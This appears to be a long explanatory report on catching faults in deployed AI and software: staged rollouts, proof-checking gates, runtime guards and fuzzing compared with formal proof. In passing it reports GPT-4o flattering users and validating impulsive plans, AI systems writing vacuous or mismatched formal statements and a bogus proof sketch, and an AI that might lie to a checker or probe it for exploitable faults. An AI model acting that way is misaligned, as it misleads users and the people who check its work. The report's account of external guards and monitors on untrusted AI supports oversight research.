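OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on a small group of users before releasing it in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that trial users seemed to like the new version and most automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no evaluation before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the positive results.

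The full release took from Thursday to Friday. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The trial had enough users to show what people preferred, but people can prefer a response that is bad for them. OpenAI had also trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used the same kind of rating to judge the trial's result. A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The hands-on testers gave a better warning, though they could not quantify it.

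The rollback was fast for a service that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million users a week. But if someone had quit a job or stopped taking medicine on the new model's advice, restoring the old model would not have undone that.

### Faults that outlast the rollout

Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe a fault that a staged rollout did not catch. Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to customers' applications, sends each new configuration to a canary group and then to wider groups, and checks errors and delays at every step. On 29 October 2025, a bad configuration passed every check because the crash came later, when the servers cleaned up memory they no longer needed. By then the configuration had spread worldwide, and the system had saved it as the "last known good" version that a rollback would restore.

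At the time, a full rollout normally took five to ten minutes. Microsoft lengthened it to about 45 minutes and made the servers finish all their processing before each health check. It also planned to give every server a separate process that loads a new configuration first and handles no customer traffic, so a crash there does no harm.

Longer waits during rollout would not have prevented the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that the faulty change began rolling out in July and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft (2026) traces the outage to three ordinary conditions that coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft's laboratories had a different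 mix of traffic and less powerful machines, on which the fault was milder. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in a key gateway stopped responding. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

The rollout system is also software and can fail. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* covers an earlier outage in which a defect made Microsoft's system send a change to all its stages at once. On 30 September 2026, network gateways reported that they were healthy before they had loaded their settings, so the updates moved on to the backup gateways too soon and some customers lost both, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026).

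Automatic responses can make a failure worse. The day before, overloaded servers for Microsoft's AI services could not connect to a database, although the database was healthy throughout. The failed connections caused a health check to restart the servers. Each restart left fewer servers to handle the same traffic, so more of them failed the check.

### Finding a fault without fixing it

Waymo noticed a dangerous fault in its driverless cars in April 2026 but had trouble repairing it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists six occasions that month when Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars handle closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco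 Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

In November, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after more of them entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country and issued another recall. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from these closed-lane incidents. A second recall the same day concerned cars that did not respond properly to police directing traffic. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the two recalls together covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles.

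Keeping the cars off freeways is a permission limit, and it contained the danger before anyone had to understand the fault. Driving into a closed lane is also a useful warning, because it is easy to recognise (a high *p*_diag in Bishop's terms) and often does no harm (a low *p*_acc). But *p*_repair was much lower than Bishop assumed for aircraft software, where he expected almost every repair to be correct once engineers had found the cause. If only one repair in three works, each fault causes three times as many failures as it would with perfect repairs.

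Waymo's trouble with school buses followed the same pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records that Waymo's monitoring found a car that had passed a stopped bus in September 2025. The company updated its software later that year, but Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after that. A construction zone or a stopped bus can look different every time, so a repair that handles the recorded cases may not handle the next one. Waymo's mileage record gave little warning about construction zones because its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

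### A clean-up job that deleted the wrong things

Cloudflare had an accident very similar to the one the record-deletion company fears. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automatic task meant to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted. The task queried another program for the blocks awaiting deletion but left a value in the request blank. The other program did not apply the incomplete condition and returned every block, and the task began deleting them all.

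The deletions happened one after another, which gave people time to react. An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks had disappeared from the internet. At that pace, all of them would have been gone in a little over three hours. Customers could restore many of the blocks themselves, but about 300 had also lost their settings, which engineers didn't finish restoring until late that evening.

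Cloudflare had tested how a customer would remove a block, but not an automatic task acting without a customer's request. Its test data also differed too much from the real data to expose the fault. A dry run on the real data would have listed all 4,306 blocks, and anyone could have seen that the list was wrong. Tuber and Trumic plan a circuit breaker that stops deletions when they happen too quickly or affect too many customers, and stored snapshots that allow a much faster rollback.

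Engineers noticed the mistake because websites, including one of Cloudflare's own, became unreachable within minutes. If the same task had deleted old customer records instead, every website would have kept working, and the task could have finished before anyone looked for a mistake.

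## How does requiring a proof work, and what does it leave unproved?

A valid proof shows that an AI's output meets its specification in every case that the model of the environment allows. It does not rule out accidents that happen because the specification leaves out something people wanted, the real world differs from the model, or the underlying software or hardware is faulty. For many AI outputs, nobody can write a specification that would make a proof worthwhile.

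### From request to decision

First, a person approves the specification. The AI then submits its output, such as a program or a list of records to delete, together with a proof that the output meets the specification. A small checker confirms that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. If every line passes and the last one states that the output meets the specification, the gate releases the output. Otherwise, the gate blocks it, and the AI can correct its work and try again.

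This arrangement grew out of proof-carrying code, a scheme from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof of its own safety. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) explains that the recipient can check the proof without trusting whoever produced the code. If the logic is sound, a false statement has no valid proof, so any attempt to prove one must break a rule in at least one line. The checker rejects that line whether the AI made a mistake or lied.

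*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for Linux. Users can load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, but the kernel first analyses each program for safety. The analysis tracks each quantity separately, so it rejects some safe programs. In one example, a program writes *u* bytes into an 800-byte space and then at most 800 − *u* more. The kernel determines only that each amount lies between 0 and 800, so it assumes the total could reach 1,600 and rejects the program. A 33-step, 852-byte proof shows that the total can never exceed 800, and the kernel can then accept the program.

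A gate will also reject correct work if the AI cannot find a proof. For the deletion job, some old records would then stay for another night. On a power grid, doing nothing can be dangerous, so the gate needs a safe fallback action.

### The deletion job in symbols

The rule that the job must never delete a younger record becomes

∀*d* ∀*t* ∀*r* ∈ J(*d*, *t*): e(date(*r*)) < *t*.

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∈ means "in", and < means "comes before". The letter *d* stands for any possible database, *t* for the date of any possible night, and *r* for a record. J(*d*, *t*) is the set of records that the job deletes from database *d* on night *t*, and date(*r*) is the date stored in the record. The function e gives the date seven years after a given date, counting 1 March as the anniversary of 29 February in a year without a leap day. In words, for every database and every night, each record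 the job deletes reached its seventh anniversary before that night.

The second clause requires the job to delete every record that is old enough:

∀*d* ∀*t* ∀*r* ∈ *d*: if e(date(*r*)) < *t*, then *r* ∈ J(*d*, *t*).

The faulty program adds seven to the year and turns 29 February 2031 into 1 January 1970. A proof that it satisfies the first clause would probably treat leap days as a separate case. For all other dates, adding seven to the year gives e(date(*r*)), so the proof works. For leap days it fails, because the program deletes a record dated 29 February 2024 on 1 January 2029, although e(date(*r*)) is 1 March 2031. The clause is therefore false, and the AI cannot prove it, however rare such records are.

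### Who states the theorem

The gate, not the AI, must set the exact theorem to be proved. If the AI could choose, it might submit this one: "If every record in the database is more than seven years old, the job deletes no younger record." That theorem is true even of a job that deletes everything, because under its assumption there are no younger records to delete.

AI systems make this kind of mistake without any intent to cheat. Tolmach and Klaus describe a system that had to translate a deliberately wrong piece of algebra into Lean. The algebra assumed that 3 to the power *x* equals 5. The system declared *x* to be a whole number, and no whole number satisfies that equation. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the wrong answer became provable. They also cite a study in which an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as well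 formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. An AI can help draft the specification, but the person who approves it has to read it closely. For the deletion job, that means reading two lines instead of the whole program.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, set out a gate for AI agents that book hotels, send documents and make payments. People agree on the constraints, and each action the agent requests must come with a proof. The gate forms the statement itself, which in simplified form is

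∀*s*: if View(*s*) = *v* and C(*s*), then (∃*s′*: D(*s*, *s′*)) and (∀*s′*: if D(*s*, *s′*), then C(*s′*)).

Here *s* is a possible current state, and *v* is what the agent can see of it. C(*s*) means that the constraints hold in *s*. D(*s*, *s′*) means that, according to the model, the action could lead from *s* to *s′*. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one". So the agent must prove that the constraints will still hold whatever the action might do, in every situation compatible with what it can see.

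Suppose an agent has spent 1,900 euros of a 2,000-euro travel budget. It wants to book a room for 90 euros, and the booking service may add a fee of up to 15 euros. Under the model, total spending could reach 2,005 euros, so the statement is false and the booking cannot go ahead. A room for 80 euros would pass. The part of the formula with ∃ is needed because the rest would be automatically true for any action the model did not cover, just like the false algebra.

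The world can also change while the gate checks the proof. Suppose the company counts seven years from a customer's last purchase. At midnight the AI proves that every record on its list is old enough, and the deletions start at 12:10. If a customer on the list buys something at 12:05, the job still deletes their record, even though their last purchase was five minutes ago. Ciliberto and colleagues make the agent prove that its action will remain acceptable for a limited period, after which the proof expires. The company could instead lock the database or repeat the date check at the moment of deletion.

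### Time zones, clocks and faulty runtimes

The specification for the deletion job compares two dates without mentioning time zones. Suppose the Los Angeles office stamps its records with the local date, and the job runs on a server in Sydney. A customer buys something in Los Angeles at 8 p.m. on 3 March 2024. When 4 March 2031 begins in Sydney, the job deletes the record because its seventh anniversary has passed by the server's calendar. In Los Angeles it is still 5 a.m. on 3 March, and the record is 15 hours short of seven years old. The proof is still valid, because the program meets its specification.

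This mistake affects nearly every record from the Los Angeles office, but each one loses less than a day. A wrong clock is much rarer and far more destructive. In the theorem, *t* is the date, but the job can only read a clock. If a bad update in 2029 sets the server's clock ten years ahead, the job deletes everything dated before 2032, which is every record the company has. The theorem still holds for the date on the clock, but the model of the environment wrongly assumed that the clock was right.

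*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it allows for everything that might really happen. Ammann calls this a sound overapproximation. For the deletion job, the model could allow the clock to be wrong by up to two days in either direction. The job would then have to prove

e(date(*r*)) + 2 days < *t*,

where *t* is now the clock reading. The company keeps each record two days longer, and the margin also takes care of the time zones. To cover a ten-year error in the same way, it would have to keep every record for an extra ten years. A monitor is a better answer to that problem. It can stop the job if the clock has jumped since the previous night or disagrees with other clocks.

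The theorem describes J as a mathematical function. It does not cover the trusted base, which is the physical computer that runs J and the compiler, database and runtime that J relies on. If the runtime, which manages the program's memory, corrupts a long list of record numbers after the job has calculated it correctly, the database will delete the wrong records. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a real memory fault in Lean's runtime, which a proved program relied on.

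The proof may even be about a different program from the one that runs. If the AI wrote a program in one language, rewrote it in Lean and proved the Lean version, an error in the rewriting can mean that the theorem doesn't apply to the original. Tolmach and Klaus cite tests in which AI models wrote formal descriptions of existing systems. Nearly all the descriptions were grammatically correct, but they scored only about 46% for agreement with the real code. A mechanical translator avoids most of this risk. Where there is none, engineers can use differential testing to compare the program with its formal version.

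### When the checker is wrong

The checker is the most sensitive part of the trusted base, because a fault there can let a false proof through. The original checker for the Linux gate had about 5,000 lines of C code that nobody had proved correct. When Cai and colleagues tried to formalise it, they found 13 bugs. For some kinds of step, the checker accepted the submitted conclusion without checking it. The researchers could forge proofs that would let unsafe programs into the kernel.

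They built a replacement, Keel, and proved that it accepts only valid proofs. It was also about 1.3 times as fast as the original. They then tested it with 64 million fuzzed inputs, partly because the proof itself assumes that certain things are correct. These include the part of the kernel that writes the statement to prove, the formal descriptions of the C language and the kernel's functions, the program that prints the final code, and the compiler.

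Lean's checker has had faults too. On 22 July 2026, its developers fixed one that a researcher found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Six days later, Lean (2026) announced a fix for another that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, true or false. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a short, nonsensical proof that Lean accepted because of a fault outside the core checker, in a function for cutting up text.

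Independently written checkers reduce this risk. Lean (2026) lists several, written in different programming languages, and points out that disagreements between them reveal bugs. One of these, nanoda, did not share the fault announced on 28 July, but it had a different fault at about the same time, and a researcher wrote a single false proof that exploited both. An honest mistake is very unlikely to do that, so requiring two checkers to agree is strong protection against non-adversarial errors, even though an attacker can defeat it. An AI that submits thousands of slightly different proofs until one passes is a harder case, because it may find a checker's fault by accident.

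### Which outputs have a usable specification

Requiring a proof works only when we can hold back an output until the proof is done and can state precisely what would make that output acceptable. Program code usually meets both conditions, as do many configurations and controller settings. Even then, the proof covers only part of what people care about.

| AI output | What a proof could establish | What would remain open |
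|---|---|---|
| Code for the deletion job | Every deleted record has an old enough stored date | Whether the stored date is true |
| Network configuration | No outside computer can reach the customer database | Whether the rules also block someone who needs access |
| Power-grid settings | No line exceeds its rated load at any demand in the model | Whether a line has weakened and needs maintenance |
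| An agent's purchases | Total spending stays within the budget | Whether the purchases are worth making |
| Medical or career advice | Perhaps that a suggested dose is below a listed maximum | Whether the advice is good for this person |

Ammann thinks proof works best in fields that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic. It works less well where the outcome depends on what particular people do. For example, whether a chatbot's answer is misleading may depend on who repeats it and in what context. Proof has the same difficulty with open-ended work such as running a department, although a gate can still enforce limits on parts of that work, such as spending.

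A formal specification can include a judgement. In the travel example of Ciliberto and colleagues, an agent may book only hotels rated at least seven out of ten, and both parties agree beforehand on an AI model to rate the hotels. The gate can then prove that every booked hotel scored seven or more, but not that the ratings are any good, so the ratings need testing like any other AI output.

### A small proved guard around an unproved system

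Engineers can often prove a small guard correct instead of proving anything about the complicated system it guards. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that needs no safety proof, a simpler backup controller that keeps the system safe, and a decision module that switches to the backup when necessary.

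The switch has to happen while the backup can still prevent the accident. Suppose an AI drives a warehouse robot towards a wall, and the backup controller simply brakes. A robot moving at speed *v* with braking deceleration *a* needs a distance of

*v*² / (2*a*)

to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is 1 metre. The robot is 1.3 metres from the wall, and the AI asks to continue at the same speed for a tenth of a second. That would leave 1.1 metres, so the guard allows it. The AI then asks to continue for another tenth of a second, which would leave only 0.9 metres. The guard refuses and brakes at once, and the robot stops 10 centimetres from the wall.

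The proof concerns this calculation and the brakes, so it holds however the AI chooses its moves. But if the floor is wet and the robot slows at only 1.5 metres per second squared, it hits the wall at about 0.8 metres per second. As with the clock, engineers can assume the worst likely floor, but the robot will then brake earlier than it usually needs to.

Engineers use the same design where much more is at stake. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. Sometimes even the backup is too complicated to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In its simulations, groups of F-16s flown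 by neural networks did not collide, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

Ammann uses this design to answer the objection that proofs about the real world can hold only for short periods. A guard may need to look only two steps ahead, provided the backup can take over from whatever state the system would then be in. But *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the protection disappears if a fault in the operating system crashes the guard or the backup controller.

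For the deletion job, the guard could be a simple date check that removes any record that's too young from the AI's list. The backup is to leave the record alone. This gives the company nearly everything a proof about the whole job would, because a computer can check each deletion directly. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) calls this validation, and gives the example of checking that a list is in order instead of verifying the program that sorted it. A proof from the AI is more useful when the gate can't test the condition directly, for instance when the condition has to hold for every demand the grid might face tomorrow.

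### Rushby's case for guarding AI from outside

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want engineers to apply this idea to AI in general. They favour "safe use of AI" (building a system that stays safe when the model is wrong) over "safe AI" (making the model itself trustworthy). Engineers can vouch for conventional software because they know how it works, but nobody knows exactly how a large neural network works. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore treat the network as an untrusted component and have something outside it check its outputs during use.

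They do not think testing is enough, because engineers also need to know how a system fails and why it has the safety properties it needs. They think training a language model to avoid mistakes will always be incomplete, because the model has "huge numbers of individually rare defects". Adams found many rare faults in IBM's software too, but most of them did little harm. The argument against relying on testing is therefore strongest for systems in which a single rare failure could be disastrous.

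The approach weakens as AI performs more of the task. In a self-driving car, conventional software can check whether a planned path leaves enough room to brake, but only if something has correctly identified the obstacles. That usually takes another AI system. Nobody can prove much about that system either, and both may miss the same pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for checkers that differ from the system they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable, but demonstrating this raises the problems of testing and common-mode failure again. They concede that correctness is hard to specify and check for a general assistant that writes letters and does research.

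### The dispute over the physical world

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are far too complicated for formal proof. Ammann largely agrees, and so does Omohundro for the networks behind current language models. Both reply that they want proofs about a model of the world and the AI's proposed outputs, not about the weights. This objection about weights therefore does not apply to a proof gate.

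They disagree much more about the physical world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses the example of the Perseverance rover. Engineers formally checked that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would be well worth having, but it would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

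Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed requiring machines that make DNA to prove that their products are safe. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson notes that the most advanced whole-cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

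Omohundro answers that a board of experts could approve a list of safe sequences. The machine would then need a proof only that it makes nothing outside the list, and nobody would have to simulate a body. Ammann suggests a cautious test of whether any protein made by a virus could help it enter a human cell, though this would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Omohundro's proposal is more convincing because comparing a sequence with a list is easy to specify. But the experts still have to decide what is safe, and a proof that the machine keeps to their list would not correct any mistakes in it.

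Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but accepts that people would also have to trust the hardware. This is a smaller problem for accidents than for sabotage, because ordinary inspections can find a wrong part that nobody is trying to hide.

Omohundro's broader claim, that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe, again assumes that a powerful AI is searching for the system's weaknesses. Dickson objects to promises of zero failures but would find rough estimates of failure rates much more reasonable. Ammann says a guarantee can be a limit on probability, such as at most a 1% chance that a part overheats. A company can use such a limit to prevent accidents, provided it also measures how often the model behind the limit is wrong.

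In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates describe well-understood, closed problems when they discuss feasibility, but claim to address general AI when they discuss importance. He also asked for a working demonstration. Keel now provides one for software, since it handles programs that companies load into Linux, but no comparable demonstration exists for a DNA laboratory or a chatbot.

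Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people will be content with AI that only writes proved software, because learned systems will do some jobs better than any explicit program, and a simple loop can turn an AI that recommends actions into one that carries them out. Omohundro replies that AI can solve any problem people want solved by accepting formal problems and returning proved solutions. Somebody would have to state each problem formally, and nobody knows how to do that for most requests for advice. A reader of Ammann's post asked what share of economically valuable work a gate could cover, and nobody who replied gave an estimate.

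## What does each find when both are applied to the same software?

When researchers test partly proved software, almost all the faults they find are outside the proved parts. Attempts at proof have uncovered hundreds of faults in libraries that fuzzers had been testing for years. These comparisons are rarely even, because researchers usually apply one method after the other has finished. They also provide little evidence of how often the faults would cause trouble in ordinary use.

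### Random programs for C compilers

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a computer can run. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers used it for three years to test compilers. Each generated program ends by printing a checksum, a single number that summarises the final values of its variables. The researchers translated each program with several compilers and compared the checksums it printed, a method called differential testing.

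The difficulty was generating programs with only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 operations with undefined behaviour, such as reading from a null pointer, after which a program may do anything. In another 52 cases, the compiler may choose between several results. Two correct compilers could disagree about a program containing any of these, so Csmith avoids them by analysing each program as it builds it and adding safety checks to the code.

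Csmith found more than 325 bugs that nobody had reported. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The developers of GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release until they are fixed. Some bugs appeared in very short pieces of code. The version of GCC that came with one release of Ubuntu mistranslated a five-line function that compares 1 with 255, so the compiled code treated 1 as larger.

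One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found wrong translations there too, but only in unproved parts of the compiler. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the proved part had none of the faults they had found in the optimising stages of every other compiler. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith had found no wrong translations, after about six years of processor time.

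This is good evidence for proof, because every compiler was given the same kind of test and only the proved stages passed. However, CompCert optimises less aggressively than GCC, which leaves fewer places for a fault. Csmith also never generated strings, floating-point numbers or functions that call themselves, so the six years of testing did not cover those.

### Bugs around proved distributed systems

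A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, called replicas, so it can keep running when one breaks. The replicas follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages and agreeing on the data. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three such systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, wrote test cases and fuzzed the network and file system.

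The researchers found 16 bugs. None were in the protocols, although the researchers had searched there specifically. Mature systems without proofs have many known protocol bugs. Eleven of the 16 bugs were in what the researchers call the shim layer, the ordinary code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications.

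Verdi's programmers assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request. If the request arrived in two pieces, the server tried to interpret the first piece and crashed. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers sent updates to one another by a method that does not guarantee delivery. If one packet was lost, users of the receiving server never saw the update it carried, and sometimes could not see later ones either. Two of the bugs in the verification tools matter particularly for a proof gate, because they could make the tools accept incorrect programs.

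The specifications, shim layers and helper scripts typically came to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a kit that tests this code instead of the proved code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Their result supports using proof for the protocols and testing for everything around them.

Jones (2017), replying on a safety engineers' mailing list in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected to the comparison with unproved systems and argued for asking which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The objection is fair, because a team that spent as long testing its protocol as Verdi's developers spent proving theirs might also have removed most of the bugs. The study cannot show whether it would have.

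Verdi's developers proved the code itself correct. More often, engineers write a formal specification of the design, and programmers then write the code by hand. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in code written this way for Raft, the protocol that Verdi also implements. Antithesis thinks these programs would have had many orders of magnitude more bugs without the formal specification. It gives no measurement to support that, but the claim is a large concession because the company sells testing tools.

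### A night of fuzzing against a proved library

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library in the proof language Lean, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan describes giving the program to an AI agent in April 2026, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up early because it knew about the proof. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried nearly 106 million inputs.

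It found two bugs, both in code the proof did not cover. One was the memory fault in Lean's runtime. When a program asks for *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is the largest number that 64 bits can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program then writes into a space that is much too small. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size can trigger this. The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. That code uses the size written in the file without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

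The fuzzers found no memory faults in the proved code, but this is limited evidence for the proof, because Lean prevents most memory faults even in programs that nobody has proved correct. The AI agent itself credited Lean's type system. The theorem was about whether the right data comes back, which crash detectors can't check. The test slightly favours proof, and it clearly shows the limits of what was proved.

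### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The most direct comparison of the two methods is in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a joint project with the company Theorem. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests for 123 open-source libraries into theorems. A fuzz test checks that a function handles each input it tries without a crash or other detectable fault. The corresponding theorem states that the function does this for every input under 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

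Claude wrote the proofs, and the small core of the Rocq proof system checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts them at about 180 million lines in total. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory fault in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, and others were logic errors.

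The result clearly favours proof, and a better oracle cannot explain most of the difference because both methods used the same requirement. But fuzzing came first and had already removed the faults that were easy to reach, so the proofs could find only what remained. Part of the difference may also come from an AI reading the code very closely. In Anthropic's later study of logic bugs, plain code review did almost as well as informal proof once the model had the rule to check.

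The theorems also have limits that a fuzz test on a real machine doesn't share. EconoTimes reports that they describe a program running as a single thread on a modelled RISC-V processor, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory. Where Claude had to repair a library first, the theorem applies to the repaired version. Claude could not complete the proof for some libraries, and the company is publishing their specifications.

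In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. The researchers then ran 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and CPython, the standard one. According to OpenNET, the results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the other 850 or so differed only in edge cases that were already known. The proof could not have revealed those differences, because it compared the interpreter with the description, not with CPython.

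### What people find while trying to write a proof

Formal work often exposes a fault long before the proof is finished. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, saw this in July 2025. Monad accepts transactions before it carries out the previous ones, so it uses balances that are three blocks old to check whether customers can pay the fee. If a customer has since spent the money and can't pay, the whole chain may stop. To prevent this, the engineers reserved part of each balance for fees.

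Their first design enforced this only for the transaction's sender. But Bob's transaction could run a program that emptied Alice's account, making her next transaction fail. An engineer found this flaw while trying to prove that accepted transactions can always be paid for. Nobody had written the code yet, so there was no program to fuzz. The proof work also exposed a similar flaw in the design of a feature that would have let customers resize their reserve.

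The proof didn't reveal a third fault because it covered a model of the design rather than the code. While one team was programming the balance check, another changed how the software reads balances and didn't explain the change well enough. The resulting code crashed one computer on Monad's test network, and only because several operations happened to overlap in a particular way. Category Labs believes a proof about the code would have caught the fault.

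The company later did prove some of its C++ code, and found undefined behaviour in a function that reads past the end of one array to reach the next. The data was in the right place, but the C++ standard lets a compiler act as if such a read never happens. A small demonstration program with the same flaw returned 123 although the value in memory was 0. Faults like this can stay hidden until someone upgrades the compiler.

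One way to avoid the problem is to prove the compiled program correct, so that the proof doesn't depend on the compiler. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues did this for the messaging service Signal in *AlphaProof Code* (2026), and Anthropic and Theorem did it for the 123 libraries. The Signal proofs still depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, the kind of material where Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs.

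Category Labs compared proof with AI code review, not with fuzzing. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the bug behind the crash on the test network when it reviewed the code and the design document. When the engineers gave it a formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, it produced a bogus one. It found the bug when they asked instead for a counterexample to the specification. The specification was therefore enough to find the bug without a completed proof. The sample is tiny, and newer models sometimes found bugs by review alone that older models had found only while attempting a proof.

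Tolmach and Klaus describe a similar case at Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code's development, asked an AI model to restate part of the company's software in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but note that finding them doesn't show the repaired code is correct. They also suggest using such formal models as the reference for fuzzing, since ordinary testing usually lacks a strong oracle.

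### Python's own interpreter

Andrews and Zhang (2026) have taken this approach furthest in *Formalizing CPython*. They had AI agents translate functions from CPython into Lean line by line. The agents tested each translation against the real Python on at least 50,000 awkward inputs, then tried to prove a statement that should always be true of it. If the statement was false, they proved that instead. A second agent then looked for faults in the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython, and the project had produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

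In the first attempt, the agents proved at least one statement about every function, and all the proofs were valid, but fewer than half of the functions that a reviewer checked passed review. One typical statement was that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is also true of a function that always crashes. The reviewer now checks whether a broken version of the function could also satisfy each proven statement. In one important file, none of the 142 functions passed the first review under this standard, and 135 passed the fifth.

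Some theorems were useful and correctly proved but still false of the real Python. For example, the copy of one function that writes JSON data did not account for the computer running out of memory, which led to a wrong conclusion about an enormous string. Andrews and Zhang caught mistakes like this by running each accepted statement as a test on the real interpreter. Their project therefore supports using proof to find faults in old code and tests to check the proofs.

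| Software | Faults that testing found | Faults that proof found or ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Wrong translations by unproved stages | Errors in the optimising stages |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | Mishandled network and disk trouble, gaps in specifications, unsound tools | Errors in the protocols |
| lean-zip | Memory fault in the runtime, crash in the unproved parser | Decompression that returns different data |
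| 123 fuzzed libraries | Crashes and memory faults that fuzzers could reach | Hundreds more that fuzzers had missed, including some logic errors |
| Monad | A timing fault, after a test computer crashed | Two design faults, undefined behaviour |
| CPython | Valid theorems that were wrong about the real program | 418 reported bugs, mostly small |

(For the three distributed systems, the middle column includes bugs that the researchers found by reading the code.)

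### How many of these faults would ordinary use trigger?

No one seems to have counted how many of the faults found only by proof would have caused an accident. The details of individual faults do give some idea, though, and they vary widely.

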